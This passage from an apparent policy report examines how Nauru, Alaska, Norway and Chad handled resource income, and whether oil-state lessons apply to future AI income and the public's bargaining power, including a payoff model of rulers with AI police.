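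The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004) reported that salaries were 11 months behind by June. Up to 3,000 foreign workers had gone unpaid for more than a year, according to Gregory in the New Zealand Herald. People with savings also struggled, because the Bank of Nauru often limited withdrawals to $100.

Landowners had a stronger claim than most people who live on resource income, because part of the trust's income was legally theirs. Their payments stopped after June 2001, and some of them sued. In one case recorded by PacLII, a database of Pacific law, the defendant said that it had no money to pay the landowners and that the government owed the trust money. In another case, before the Supreme Court of Nauru, lawyers for both sides agreed that one man's claim came to A$3.8 million. Unlike most citizens of the Gulf monarchies who lose a benefit, these landowners could sue, but a judgment was worth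 little because the trust could not pay.

### Health and schooling

Nauruans' health was already poor when they were rich, despite free medical care. *Prevalence and risk factors of diabetes and impaired fasting glucose in Nauru* reports that 34.4% had diabetes in 1975, the second-highest rate recorded anywhere up to then. Later surveys found 29.0% in 1976 and 23.9% in 1982. Hughes gives a figure of 40% for 2004 but cites no survey, so it is weak evidence that diabetes became more common as the money ran out. Researchers have blamed the disease on imported processed food, inactivity and genetic susceptibility.

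Average income has recovered better than health or schooling. Output per head was US$13,592 in the year to June 2024, according to the IMF's *Republic of Nauru 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Yet 25 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five, and only 61% of secondary-age pupils attend school. The income figure is a poor measure of what families have, because it depends on Australian payments to the government. The IMF also describes Nauru's economic data as weak, which makes the figure less reliable.

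### Income from Australia and from tuna

Australia began sending asylum seekers to Nauru in 2001, closed the processing centre there in 2008 and reopened it in 2012. The IMF estimates that the centre brought Nauru's government about A$183 million in the year to June 2025. That was 63% of the government's revenue before grants, or roughly A$15,000 per resident. The centre held little more than 90 people after it resumed operations in 2024. Australia pays mainly to keep the centre available, and paid heavily even when it was almost empty.

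Nauru's other main source of income is the fees that foreign fleets pay to fish for tuna. Nauru and seven other Pacific states control about a quarter of the world's tuna supply, and Howes and Surandiran attribute a large increase in these states' fees to a common licensing scheme and high tuna prices. Nauru's fees came to A$52 million in the year to June 2025. Tuna can last indefinitely if the fleets do not overfish, but the fees still vary with the price.

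On 29 August 2025 Nauru agreed to take people who have no legal right to stay in Australia, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Statement on Nauru MOU* (2025). They include convicted criminals whom Australia released from immigration detention after a High Court ruling. *'Exploitation': Australia criticised over Nauru deal* (Giannini, 2025) reports that Australia promised to pay A$20 million when the first person arrived and to put A$388 million into a joint trust fund. With further payments of A$70 million a year, the deal would cost about A$2.5 billion over 30 years for up to 354 people, according to *Australia's deportation deal with Nauru to cost $2.5b* (Ikonomou and Giannini, 2025). That is about A$7 million for each person sent, and A$200,000 for each resident of Nauru.

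Australia had paid the first A$408 million by September 2026, according to *The scandal of Nauru Airlines and Australia's offshore detention regime* (Feik 2026). The later payments are less certain. The IMF says they depend on how many people Nauru receives, and Ikonomou and Giannini report that Australia could stop them.

A separate treaty gives Nauru A$100 million in budget support and A$40 million for policing over five years, according to DFAT's *Nauru country brief*. In return, Australia gets an effective veto over Nauru's agreements with other countries on security, including banking and telecommunications (Michael West Media, *Australia to probe $1b Chinese company deal with Nauru*, 2025). The treaty does not give Nauruans Australian citizenship (Atkinson, *Posts falsely claim treaty grants citizenship rights*, 2026), so they could not simply move to Australia if the money stopped.

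Nauru has some bargaining power, because few other countries would take these people. But only Australia pays for the processing centre, whereas Nauru could sell its phosphate to farmers in many countries. In *Tough Love Key to Nauru's Future*, Hughes (2008) urged Australia's new government to remove the centre, which then supplied a fifth of Nauru's income. The centre closed within weeks, as a result of an Australian election in which Nauruans had no vote.

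### The new trust fund

Nauru set up a new fund, the Intergenerational Trust Fund, in November 2015. It is meant to pay for education, health, the environment and infrastructure, but only after 2035, according to IFSWF's *Intergenerational Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of Naoero*. The IMF gives the year as 2033.

The government has committed to pay 10 to 12% of its domestic revenue into the fund in any year when that revenue exceeds A$100 million. Foreign donors also contribute, and Howes and Surandiran explain that some help manage the fund to prevent further mismanagement. Separate budget rules require the government to avoid deficits, limit its wage bill and keep at least two months' spending in cash. It met all three in the year to June 2025.

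The fund held A$412 million in May 2025, after earning an average of 8.7% a year. But it relies on donors, and Taiwan is withdrawing its share, about A$40 million, because Nauru switched diplomatic recognition to China. The A$388 million from the deportation agreement goes into a second fund, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

The first fund is far too small to replace Australia's payments. If it reaches its target of A$700 million by 2033, the IMF expects it to provide A$20 million to A$25 million a year without shrinking in real terms. The government spent A$350 million in the year to June 2025. The government also still tends to spend more when it earns more, and the IMF finds that this tendency is among the strongest in the Pacific.

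### Elections without oversight

Nauru's leaders could not ignore the public the way a Gulf monarch might. Nauruans have elected their parliament since independence, and in 2004 it had one member for every 320 voters, compared with one for about 100,000 in Australia, so a politician could lose a seat by upsetting a few families. The government shared the phosphate income with voters through jobs, services and freedom from income tax. It could afford this because Nauru had few citizens, as Qatar does.

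Nobody made the government account for the savings. Hughes reports that official accounts were years overdue and that ministers travelled the world making investments on impulse. She thinks people entered parliament largely for the financial opportunities. A group of young Nauruans tried to form a party in 2001 but failed.

Moore's argument about taxation helps to explain this. Taxpayers' representatives have reason to watch for waste, but Nauruans paid no income tax, and as long as the government could borrow, its losses did not reduce their benefits. Voters may also have preferred to spend the money at once, as many Venezuelans did in 2012. So rents can weaken oversight even where the government depends on its citizens' votes. Nauru's small population made oversight harder still, because few people had the training to check an investment or recognise a swindle.

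Hughes would have paid the phosphate income directly to individuals and funded the government through an income tax. She accepts that some people would have wasted their money, but no single minister could then have lost everyone's savings. The government lost money that legally belonged to landowners, which supports her argument. But royalties go to landowners, so paying out all the income that way would have left families with little phosphate land much poorer than their neighbours.

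Nauruans still have trouble checking where their money comes from. Australia refused to release the text of the 2025 agreement, saying its release could harm relations with Nauru, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Nauru accepts deportees from Australia as 'non-citizen residents'*. The terms for the processing centre are also confidential, and even the IMF has to estimate what Nauru earns from it.

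## Funds and legal rules meant to protect the public's share

Nauru's landowners had a legal right to income from a trust, but the right was worth little once the government had lost the money. Alaska, Norway and Chad adopted rules to stop officials from spending or diverting resource income, and proposals for AI funds often use Alaska and Norway as models. People in power later had strong reasons to break each of these rules, so the three cases are a useful test of whether law can protect citizens who have little bargaining power.

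### Alaska's fund and dividend

In the mid-1970s Alaskans expected their state to receive a lot of oil money, and many feared that politicians would waste it. Governor Jay Hammond proposed saving part of it, and in 1976 voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that created the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25% of the state's royalties and certain other mineral income must go into the fund's principal, which the state can invest but cannot spend without another constitutional amendment. The legislature decides how to use the investment income.

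In 1980 the legislature decided to pay some of that income to residents, with larger payments for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to equal protection. The state therefore paid everyone the same amount, $1,000, when the first dividends went out in 1982, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The formula has hardly changed since:

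Dividend = fund income over the last five years × 21% × 50% ÷ number of eligible residents

Residents are due about half of 21% of the fund's income over five years, and that 21% is slightly more than an average year's income. Using five years' income keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the dividend. The dividend covers more people, with fewer conditions, than most benefits in this report. Adults and children qualify after living in the state for a full calendar year, whatever their income, although the state excludes some people with criminal convictions.

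### The 2016 veto

After oil prices fell, Alaska had a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority but never held a vote. Walker later said the cut was necessary to preserve future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

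State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the dividend law had already committed the money, so the legislature did not need to vote on it each year and the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue in advance, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to weigh all spending against other needs each year. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but not income coming out of it. Dividends therefore have to "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

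Alaskans could challenge their governor before independent judges, which gave them much better redress than citizens of the Gulf monarchies. They lost because the dividend formula was only an ordinary law and the constitution overrode it. The formula is still law, but governors and legislators can now ignore it, as the plaintiffs complained in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

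### What the formula would have paid in 2026

For the 2026 dividend, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked the legislature for the full formula amount, $2,365.9 million. This implies that he expected the fund to earn about $22.5 billion over the five years:

$22.53 billion × 21% = $4.73 billion

$4.73 billion × 50% = $2.37 billion

$2.37 billion ÷ 648,000 people = $3,650 each

The $3,650 forecast comes from the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor's Budget* (2026). By October, Keithley put the formula amount at about $3,900 in *The Friday column* (2026). Keithley campaigns for full dividends, but the higher figure is plausible because the fund had a very good year.

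A draft budget in Alaska's House of Representatives went from no dividend to a full one, the Juneau Independent reported, before the House settled on about $1,500. The Senate cut this to $1,000, and the final budget provided $674.1 million, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). Residents received $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

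| Year | Formula payment | Actual payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2025 | About $3,900 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | About $3,900 | $1,200 | 31% |

A family of four therefore received $4,800 in 2026 instead of about $15,600. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

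The legislature cut the dividend because the state could not pay it in full without giving up something else. By the budget office's figures, the state expected $6.2 billion in general revenue and planned to spend $5.4 billion before paying any dividends. A full dividend would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion, and the state had only about $3 billion in its budget reserve. The dividend would also have cost more than any other item in the general budget, including education.

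Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so legislators now balance the budget largely by withholding dividends. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who calls this "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Losing $2,700 takes 13.5% of a $20,000 income but only 1.4% of a $200,000 one. Poorer Alaskans also depend on the schools and medical care that the withheld money pays for, but an income tax could pay for the same services while taking less from poorer residents.

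### What Alaska's constitution does protect

The fund's principal has fared much better than the dividend. In June 2026 it was $59.4 billion, plus $14.4 billion in gains on unsold investments, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026). A separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary vote, held $10.6 billion in addition to the $4 billion set aside for the coming budget.

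Politicians who needed money cut the dividend and left the principal alone. They answered to the same voters and courts in both cases, so this is good evidence that the constitution helped protect the principal. That protection has faced only a fairly easy test so far, though, because the state could always spend from the earnings reserve instead. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) gives a 33% chance that the reserve will be too small for a planned withdrawal at some point by 2036. The fund's trustees want to amend the constitution to merge the two accounts, so that a run of poor earnings would not interrupt the yearly withdrawal.

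Inflation can also reduce the principal's real value even if no one spends it. The legislature has to vote each year to add enough to make up for rising prices. It did not approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, but it approved a similar sum for the next year.

### Norway's fund and spending rule

Norway's fund is much larger than Alaska's but has weaker legal protection. The government puts its oil and gas income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests abroad and holds about $2 trillion. According to the IMF, the fund was worth about 4.9 times Norway's mainland GDP, which excludes oil and gas, in 2024. Norwegians receive no dividend. The government spends withdrawals from the fund on public services, along with tax revenue.

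Since 2001 Norway has followed a rule that withdrawals from its oil fund should, on average over the business cycle, be no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first assumed a return of 4% and lowered this to 3% in 2017. It measures withdrawals by the gap between its spending and its non-oil revenue, adjusted for temporary booms and slumps. The rule lets it spend more in bad years and less in good ones. It used 3.6% of the fund in 2021, during the pandemic, and proposed using 2.6% in 2022, according to IPE, a magazine about pension investment. The 2026 figure is 2.7%, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*.

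This rule is a political commitment that no court would enforce. Parliament could exceed it in any year's budget by a simple majority. Norwegian politicians keep to it mainly because the country had democratic institutions and an experienced civil service before it found oil. Norway has had a constitution since 1814 and governments that answer to parliament since 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913. Its civil servants had also been licensing private hydropower plants since the early 1900s, so they had experience bargaining with companies over a natural resource.

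Companies discovered large amounts of oil off Norway in 1969, but parliament did not create the fund until 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund resulted from Norway's strong institutions, so it cannot explain them. This fits Wiens's argument that citizens who already control their government can decide what happens to the rent. Countries that hope to get Norway's results by copying its fund may therefore be disappointed.

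Norway's government also still depends on its taxpayers. Fund withdrawals would cover 26.8% of spending in the proposed 2026 budget, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, and other revenue, mostly taxes, would cover the rest. By Moore's reasoning, people who pay that much have good reason to watch how the government spends their money.

But Norway's dependence on the fund is growing. Norwegian Government figures put withdrawals at 10.4% of mainland output in 2024 and 12.6% in the revised budget for 2026. Aid to Ukraine explains part of the increase. The fund has also grown much faster than the economy, so withdrawing the same percentage now provides a larger share of output. If the fund is worth 490% of mainland output, withdrawing 3% provides 14.7% of output. If a market fall then cut the fund's value by a third, 3% would provide only 9.8%, and the government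 would have to find almost 5% of output elsewhere or break its rule. The IMF wants Norway to strengthen its budget framework, partly because spending tends to rise in good times.

### Chad's revenue law

In the late 1990s Chad was one of the world's poorest countries, with an average income of about a dollar a day and a recent history of civil war. It was landlocked, so exporting its oil required a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon. The oil companies, led by ExxonMobil, and their banks would build it only if an institution such as the World Bank took part. The Bank made its participation conditional on a law about how Chad would spend the money, according to GlobalCapital.

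Chad's parliament approved the law on 30 December 1998, according to the World Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*, and it became known as the 1999 revenue law. It divided every $100 of royalties as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings for future generations | $10.00 |
| Health, education, roads and other priority sectors | $72.00 |
| The region that produces the oil | $4.50 |
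| The general budget | $13.50 |

The companies were to pay this money into an account in London. A committee of nine, including four members from civil society groups, had to approve spending plans, but it had no power to enforce its decisions. These details come from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

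The oil money started to arrive in late 2003, sooner and in much larger amounts than expected. In 2005 the government asked to change the law, and the Bank urged it to wait. On 29 December parliament changed the law anyway, abolishing the savings fund, letting the government spend the $36 million already in it, and adding security to the list of priority sectors. In January 2006 the Bank suspended about $124 million in aid, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006), and froze the London account.

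Freezing the account was less effective than it sounds. One person told the evaluators that the lockbox "turned out to be made of tissue paper". The oil companies stopped paying into the account for a time at the government's request, after the Bank and another lender had agreed to waive the requirement that they do so.

In July 2006 the Bank accepted the end of the savings fund in return for Chad's promise to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors, which no longer included security. In 2007 the share was about 58%, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. The Bank then asked Chad to repay what it still owed on three loans. Chad repaid $65.7 million in September 2008, and the Bank gave up its role in managing the oil revenue.

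Chad could easily afford the repayment. Its annual revenue had grown from $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, so $65.7 million was about 12 days' income. The Bank's bargaining power had been greatest before construction, when refusing to take part could have delayed or stopped the project. Once the pipeline was running, the Bank could only withhold aid, which Chad's government no longer needed much.

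The evaluators found that more children were in primary school and more people had clean water, but that child mortality had risen and corruption had worsened. They think Chad still spent more on priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. That judgment is plausible, but it comes from the Bank's own evaluation unit, and nobody can observe what Chad would have spent otherwise.

The evaluators mainly blame the Chadian government's lack of commitment, while the government blames the war, in which rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008. Both explanations fit the earlier payoff calculation. Chad's oil revenue was less than $200 a year per person, so welfare would have used up much of it, and President Idriss Déby probably thought weapons would do more to keep him in power.

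### Who could enforce each rule

| Rule | Who can change or ignore it | Who can enforce it | Main cost of breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's ban on spending the principal | Two-thirds of each house, with voters' approval | Courts | A lawsuit the state would probably lose | Intact since 1976 |
| Alaska's dividend formula | The legislature or the governor | Voters | Lost votes | Often ignored since 2016 |
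| Norway's spending rule | A majority in parliament | Voters and rival parties | Lost votes and trust | Mostly kept |
| Chad's revenue law | The president and a compliant parliament | The World Bank | Suspended aid and early repayment | Rewritten about two years after the first oil revenue |

Alaska and Chad both wrote their rules before most of the money arrived, when nobody yet depended on spending it. That timing seems wise, but it was not enough in Chad, where only a foreign lender was willing to enforce the law, and the lender's influence declined as oil revenue grew. Chadian citizens had the most to lose but no effective way to enforce the law. Their president removed the limit on his own terms in office in the same year that parliament rewrote the revenue law.

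Law therefore did not replace bargaining power in any of the three cases. In Alaska, law preserved part of a bargain that voters had made, because courts outside the governor's control would defend it. Alaska is also part of a larger country, so its governor has no independent army and cannot cancel elections, and the US Supreme Court was able to strike down the state's first dividend plan. A national ruler who controls the courts and the army faces none of these limits.

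### Whether voters would spend the fund too fast

Public control of a fund is also risky because voters may prefer to spend the money now. Elected governments in Venezuela and Nauru used up their savings. Since 2020, Alaska's legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

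Alaska limits total yearly withdrawals for dividends and state services to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. This limit is also an ordinary law. The withdrawal for the current budget is $4 billion, or about 4.3% of the fund's value in June 2026. The legislature's analysts expect the fund to earn 7.3% a year and inflation to be 2.5%, which leaves about 4.8% to spend without reducing the fund's real value. If the state had paid full dividends in 2026 and taken the additional $1.5 billion from the fund, it would have withdrawn about 6%. Norway withdraws less than half that share of its fund.

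But legislators want to spend the money too. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskans opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget, even after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. They probably feared for their dividends, which gave them a personal reason to guard the fund. The legislature began to use the earnings for state services anyway in 2018. Since then the state has withdrawn $26.4 billion for services and dividends, more than the $24.4 billion it set aside for dividends in all the years before, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). These figures are not adjusted for inflation. About five-sixths of the latest withdrawal goes to services.

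Alaska could pay full dividends without draining its fund if it taxed incomes to pay for services, as Hughes proposed for Nauru. High earners would lose from that change and most poorer families would gain. The annual dispute over the dividend is therefore partly about who should pay for the government, and a rule that only limits withdrawals cannot settle that.

Stricter rules would prevent overspending but could also keep money from people who need it urgently. Chad's law set aside a tenth of the oil income for future generations in a country where many children were dying. The government said civil society groups had wanted to abolish the savings fund. The evaluators doubted that this was the real reason for abolishing it, but a poor country can reasonably choose clinics over savings. Kuwait had an even stricter rule, a 1976 decree that forbade any withdrawals from its reserve for future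 generations, but the government drew on the reserve during the Iraqi occupation, when its citizens needed the money.

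## How far the comparison carries over to AI income

Alaskans and Norwegians kept their funds largely intact because voters or courts had power over the officials in charge. Several writers on AI fear that ordinary people will lose this power once governments and companies no longer need their work, and they cite oil states as evidence.

### From the resource curse to the "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the fullest case that the comparison carries over in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government funded by income taxes gains from schools, courts and a safety net, since educated people with some security earn more. If AI did every job better and more cheaply, the government would tax AI companies instead, and spending on the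 public would bring it no return. They add that a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind countries that did not.

Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. According to the essays, the curse will be taking hold when other governments' revenue looks more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. By that standard Norway would already be cursed, but the essays praise it as the country that escaped. The share of revenue alone is therefore a poor warning sign.

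Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion about taxes. They think this could happen unplanned, as each company and government adopts AI to keep up with its rivals. They also see a danger in redistribution, the obvious remedy, because people who live on government payments lose economic influence over the government while it gains economic influence over them. In one of their scenarios, people stay rich but lose their say, which resembles life in the Gulf monarchies much more than in Equatorial Guinea.

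### Errors in the oil evidence

Drago and Laine list Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as states that earn most of their money from resources, but their own figure for Norway is 30%. Their main example of neglect is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals and is one of the world's five poorest countries. But untapped minerals produce no rent, and the World Bank passage they quote attributes the country's poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Simon Lermen, replying to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to be useful examples.

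Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better pair, which Drago and Laine take from Eibl and Hertog. They quote the passage where Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers, all else being equal, to enrich themselves and provide little welfare. In their next sentence, Eibl and Hertog say that this changes when rulers face a serious threat to their survival. Drago and Laine discuss threats near the end of their essay, but only as a less relevant way out of the curse. They treat this change as an exception, although it is what Eibl and Hertog set out to explain.

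Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This was true of Venezuela at the worst of its collapse, but it is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most working Saudis had state jobs in 2016, and by then Oman had cut child mortality to well below the Middle Eastern average.

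Saudis receive generous benefits, but the king can change them by decree, and citizens who object take a serious risk. A public that lived on AI income could be in the same position, and poverty statistics would not show it.

Drago and Laine also suggest that Saudi Arabia has improved its treatment of women because it is diversifying away from oil. But in the same years its courts began punishing critics much more harshly, so diversification has not given Saudis more political voice in general.

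### Income without workers

AI income most resembles oil income in that few people may be needed to earn it. AI could reduce a ruler's need for workers more than oil does, because the ruler of an oil state still needs clerks, teachers and police officers, and AI might replace many of them too.

People in most countries still earn their living by working. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Most Gulf citizens, by contrast, had no comparable place in a modern economy and no vote when the oil money came. Workers and taxpayers in today's democracies could use the bargaining power they still have to secure a share of AI income before they need it.

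In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine recommend building AI that makes people more productive, so that governments and companies still need them. They expected this to be possible for at least a few years, partly because a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggested that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Progress has sped up since then, so seven years now looks too long, and there may not be much time to act on the recommendation.

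### Customers and owners

Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, so poverty at home does not hurt their sales. American AI companies also sell to businesses and consumers at home, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so these companies might have a reason to keep the public solvent.

Companies' need for customers is a weak reason for them to fund the public's income. A company that receives 1% of all consumer spending and gives the public $100 gets back about $1 in sales. A tax on every company would stop the others from benefiting at its expense, but companies as a group would still be paying for their customers' purchases. Consumers have bargaining power as long as their money comes from a source other than the companies. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to trade more with one another in land, energy, chips and robots, and to depend less on ordinary buyers.

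Ownership is a more important difference. Most oil states own their oil, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder democracy after governments took the rents from foreign companies, so private ownership might seem safer for citizens' political voice. A government that must tax several companies has less freedom than one that owns the wells.

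But Moore's history of taxation suggests that AI companies would gain from that rather than voters. English kings bargained with merchants because merchants paid a large share of the taxes and could leave. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have similar reason to bargain with them. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by moving ownership of their digital assets to low-tax countries. Data centres are much harder to move, which gives the governments that host them some power over the companies.

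### Whether AI income can run out

Drago and Laine argue that a country cannot run out of AI as it can run out of oil, so a government living on AI income would have less reason to develop other industries. AI income does not depend on a deposit that can run out, as Nauru's income did. But rent is the price minus the cost, so competition can eliminate it by lowering prices, even while AI use grows.

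*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models two ways computing capacity might affect the economy. In one, capacity is fixed but technical progress lets each chip do more, and demand for AI does not grow. The rent on computing then falls almost to zero. In the other, there is never enough capacity to meet demand, and the rent rises. A public that lived on AI rents would need chips, electricity or the best models to stay scarce.

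Competition may already be limiting AI rents. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic are worried about Chinese rivals and struggling to make a profit.

A fall in the price of AI would hurt the public less than a fall in the oil price hurts Saudis, because people would also pay less for anything AI produces. But they would still need housing, food and electricity. If their dividend fell by half and their rent stayed the same, cheaper software would make up for little of the loss.

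### Countries without leading AI companies

Most countries are in a weaker position than the oil states were. Foreign oil companies had to pay a government for access to the oil under its territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies present themselves as offering the resource to countries. In the 1970s governments could take over their oilfields and keep producing. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would have the machines but might never receive the company's next model.

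*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates how this could affect the United Kingdom if foreigners owned the AI. The table gives AI rents as a share of British output and the share of the country's capital that foreigners would eventually own.

| Assumption | AI rents | Foreign ownership |
|---|---|---|
| AI owners charge a constant markup | About 12% | About 70% |
| They can charge more as AI becomes essential | About 25% | 82% |
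| They charge more and also take over production from other firms | Nearly 50% | 95 to 99% |

The policy option that raised the most brought the government about 5.2% of output, roughly a fifth of the 25% that Daoud says advanced economies collect in tax. The study recommends combining a tax on robots, a tax on digital services and more domestic computing capacity. The study's results are scenarios rather than forecasts, but even the mildest scenario leaves most of the country's capital foreign-owned.

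Such a country would depend on foreigners much as Nauru depends on Australia. Its citizens could vote out their own government but not the American one, and their main bargaining power would be control over access to their market. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure in return for a share of the wealth. This would give the public some ownership before foreigners held most of it.

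### When police and soldiers are machines

The most worrying difference concerns revolt. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers become generous because they fear an organised mass movement. If they are right, anything that makes revolt less dangerous to rulers should make them less generous. Repression is risky today largely because rulers need other people to carry it out.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government's need for soldiers restrains it in two ways. If it treats its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order to shoot. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. Governments could also use AI surveillance to find the organisers of a movement while it was still small, so the kind of threat that led Oman's rulers to build schools might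 never develop.

In the earlier payoff example, the ruler has revenue of 100, and welfare costs 20. With human police, welfare raises a threatened ruler's chance of survival from 0.70 to 0.95. To see how AI police affect the ruler's incentives, suppose they raise the chance of survival without welfare from 0.70 to 0.93 and nothing else changes.

| Ruler's security forces | Chance of survival without and with welfare | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from sharing | Most the ruler would pay for welfare |
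|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.70 and 0.95 | 70 | 76 | 26.3 |
| AI | 0.93 and 0.95 | 93 | 76 | 2.1 |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

Most the ruler would pay = revenue × (1 − survival without welfare ÷ survival with welfare)

The public is just as poor and angry in both rows, and welfare makes the ruler just as safe. But the most the ruler would pay for it falls by 92%, from 26.3 to 2.1. The example leaves out the cost of the AI police, but even if they cost 10, keeping the rest would yield 0.93 × 90 = 83.7, which is still more than sharing would.

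AI police would also make existing benefits less secure. In the earlier example, abolishing a welfare programme gave opponents a common cause and reduced the ruler's chance of survival to 0.75. The ruler's expected payoff was 77.6 from keeping the programme and 75 from abolishing it. If AI police could contain the protests and raise the chance of survival after abolition to 0.93, the payoff from abolishing the programme would rise to 93, well above the 77.6 from keeping it.

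Drago and Laine give a similar argument for not counting on revolt, and add that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repression. Oman's record is more encouraging, since the government kept its services long after the leftist movements had disappeared. But if fear of a backlash preserved those services, Omanis could lose that protection too.

The 0.93 is an assumption, because no state has yet replaced most of its police and soldiers with machines. Kulveit and colleagues add the condition that the ruler must be able to control the AI systems. Drago and Laine expect cheap autonomous drones to help states defeat uprisings, but rebels can use cheap drones too. Surveillance is more likely to favour the government, which can demand access to phone networks, bank records and cameras.

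A ruler with AI police would still depend on the people who supply and maintain them. In 1970 British forces in Oman had instructions to support Qaboos if his coup succeeded. A foreign company that could switch off a ruler's police would have similar power over him. This dependence would not do much for the public, however, because the suppliers and engineers would be few enough for the ruler to pay individually. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to deal with rivals inside the elite in the same way.

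### Votes, rivals and goodwill

Citizens of an established democracy do not need to threaten a revolt to get welfare, because they can vote the government out. Suppose a government with revenue of 100 has a 0.30 chance of re-election without welfare and a 0.60 chance with it. If welfare costs 20, the government's expected payoff is 0.60 × 80 = 48 with welfare and 0.30 × 100 = 30 without it. Better police do not change these numbers as long as the government obeys the result of the election.

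Many voters already want a share of AI wealth. In *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, Tilo (2026) reports that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. Wiens's bargaining model suggests that people who already control their government can decide what happens to a new source of rent. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

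*The Intelligence Curse* argues that citizens can remove their leaders partly because leaders need them for the economy and the army. If so, elections would become easier to ignore as AI took over both. Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the assembly in 2015 and still could not restrain a president who controlled the courts and the oil company. But Venezuela's institutions were weaker than those of most rich democracies, and its president still relied on human soldiers. The case shows that a president with enough allies can defeat an elected assembly, but not that AI makes this likely elsewhere.

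People may also keep some influence as owners. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which people remain part of the economy as investors and consumers, even if AI does nearly all the work. Gulf citizens personally own very little of the oil industry. Millions of Saudis bought shares when Aramco went public in 2019, but the government sold only about 1.5% of the company. By contrast, many people in rich countries own shares in many companies through their pensions, and shares pay an income without any decision by a ruler. But many people own no shares, and owners still need a court that will enforce their rights and a company or trust that can pay. Nauru's landowners had legal rights to their trust income but received nothing for years.

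Rivalry within the elite sometimes helps the public. Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah registered large numbers of Bedouin as Kuwaiti citizens because he wanted their support in parliament. Rivals compete for the public's support when the public can supply something they can use, such as votes or soldiers. If elections stop mattering and machines do the fighting, a challenger will need engineers and computing power more than popular support. Rivalry is therefore useful as an added protection where elections matter, but it is a poor replacement for them.

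Some rulers and company owners will also want to help people who can do nothing for them. In the example with AI police, sharing costs the ruler 17 in expected revenue (93 − 76), so a ruler would need a lot of goodwill to share. Goodwill can also end when a new ruler takes over. Kuwait's current emir has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people whom earlier governments had accepted.

### If provision becomes very cheap

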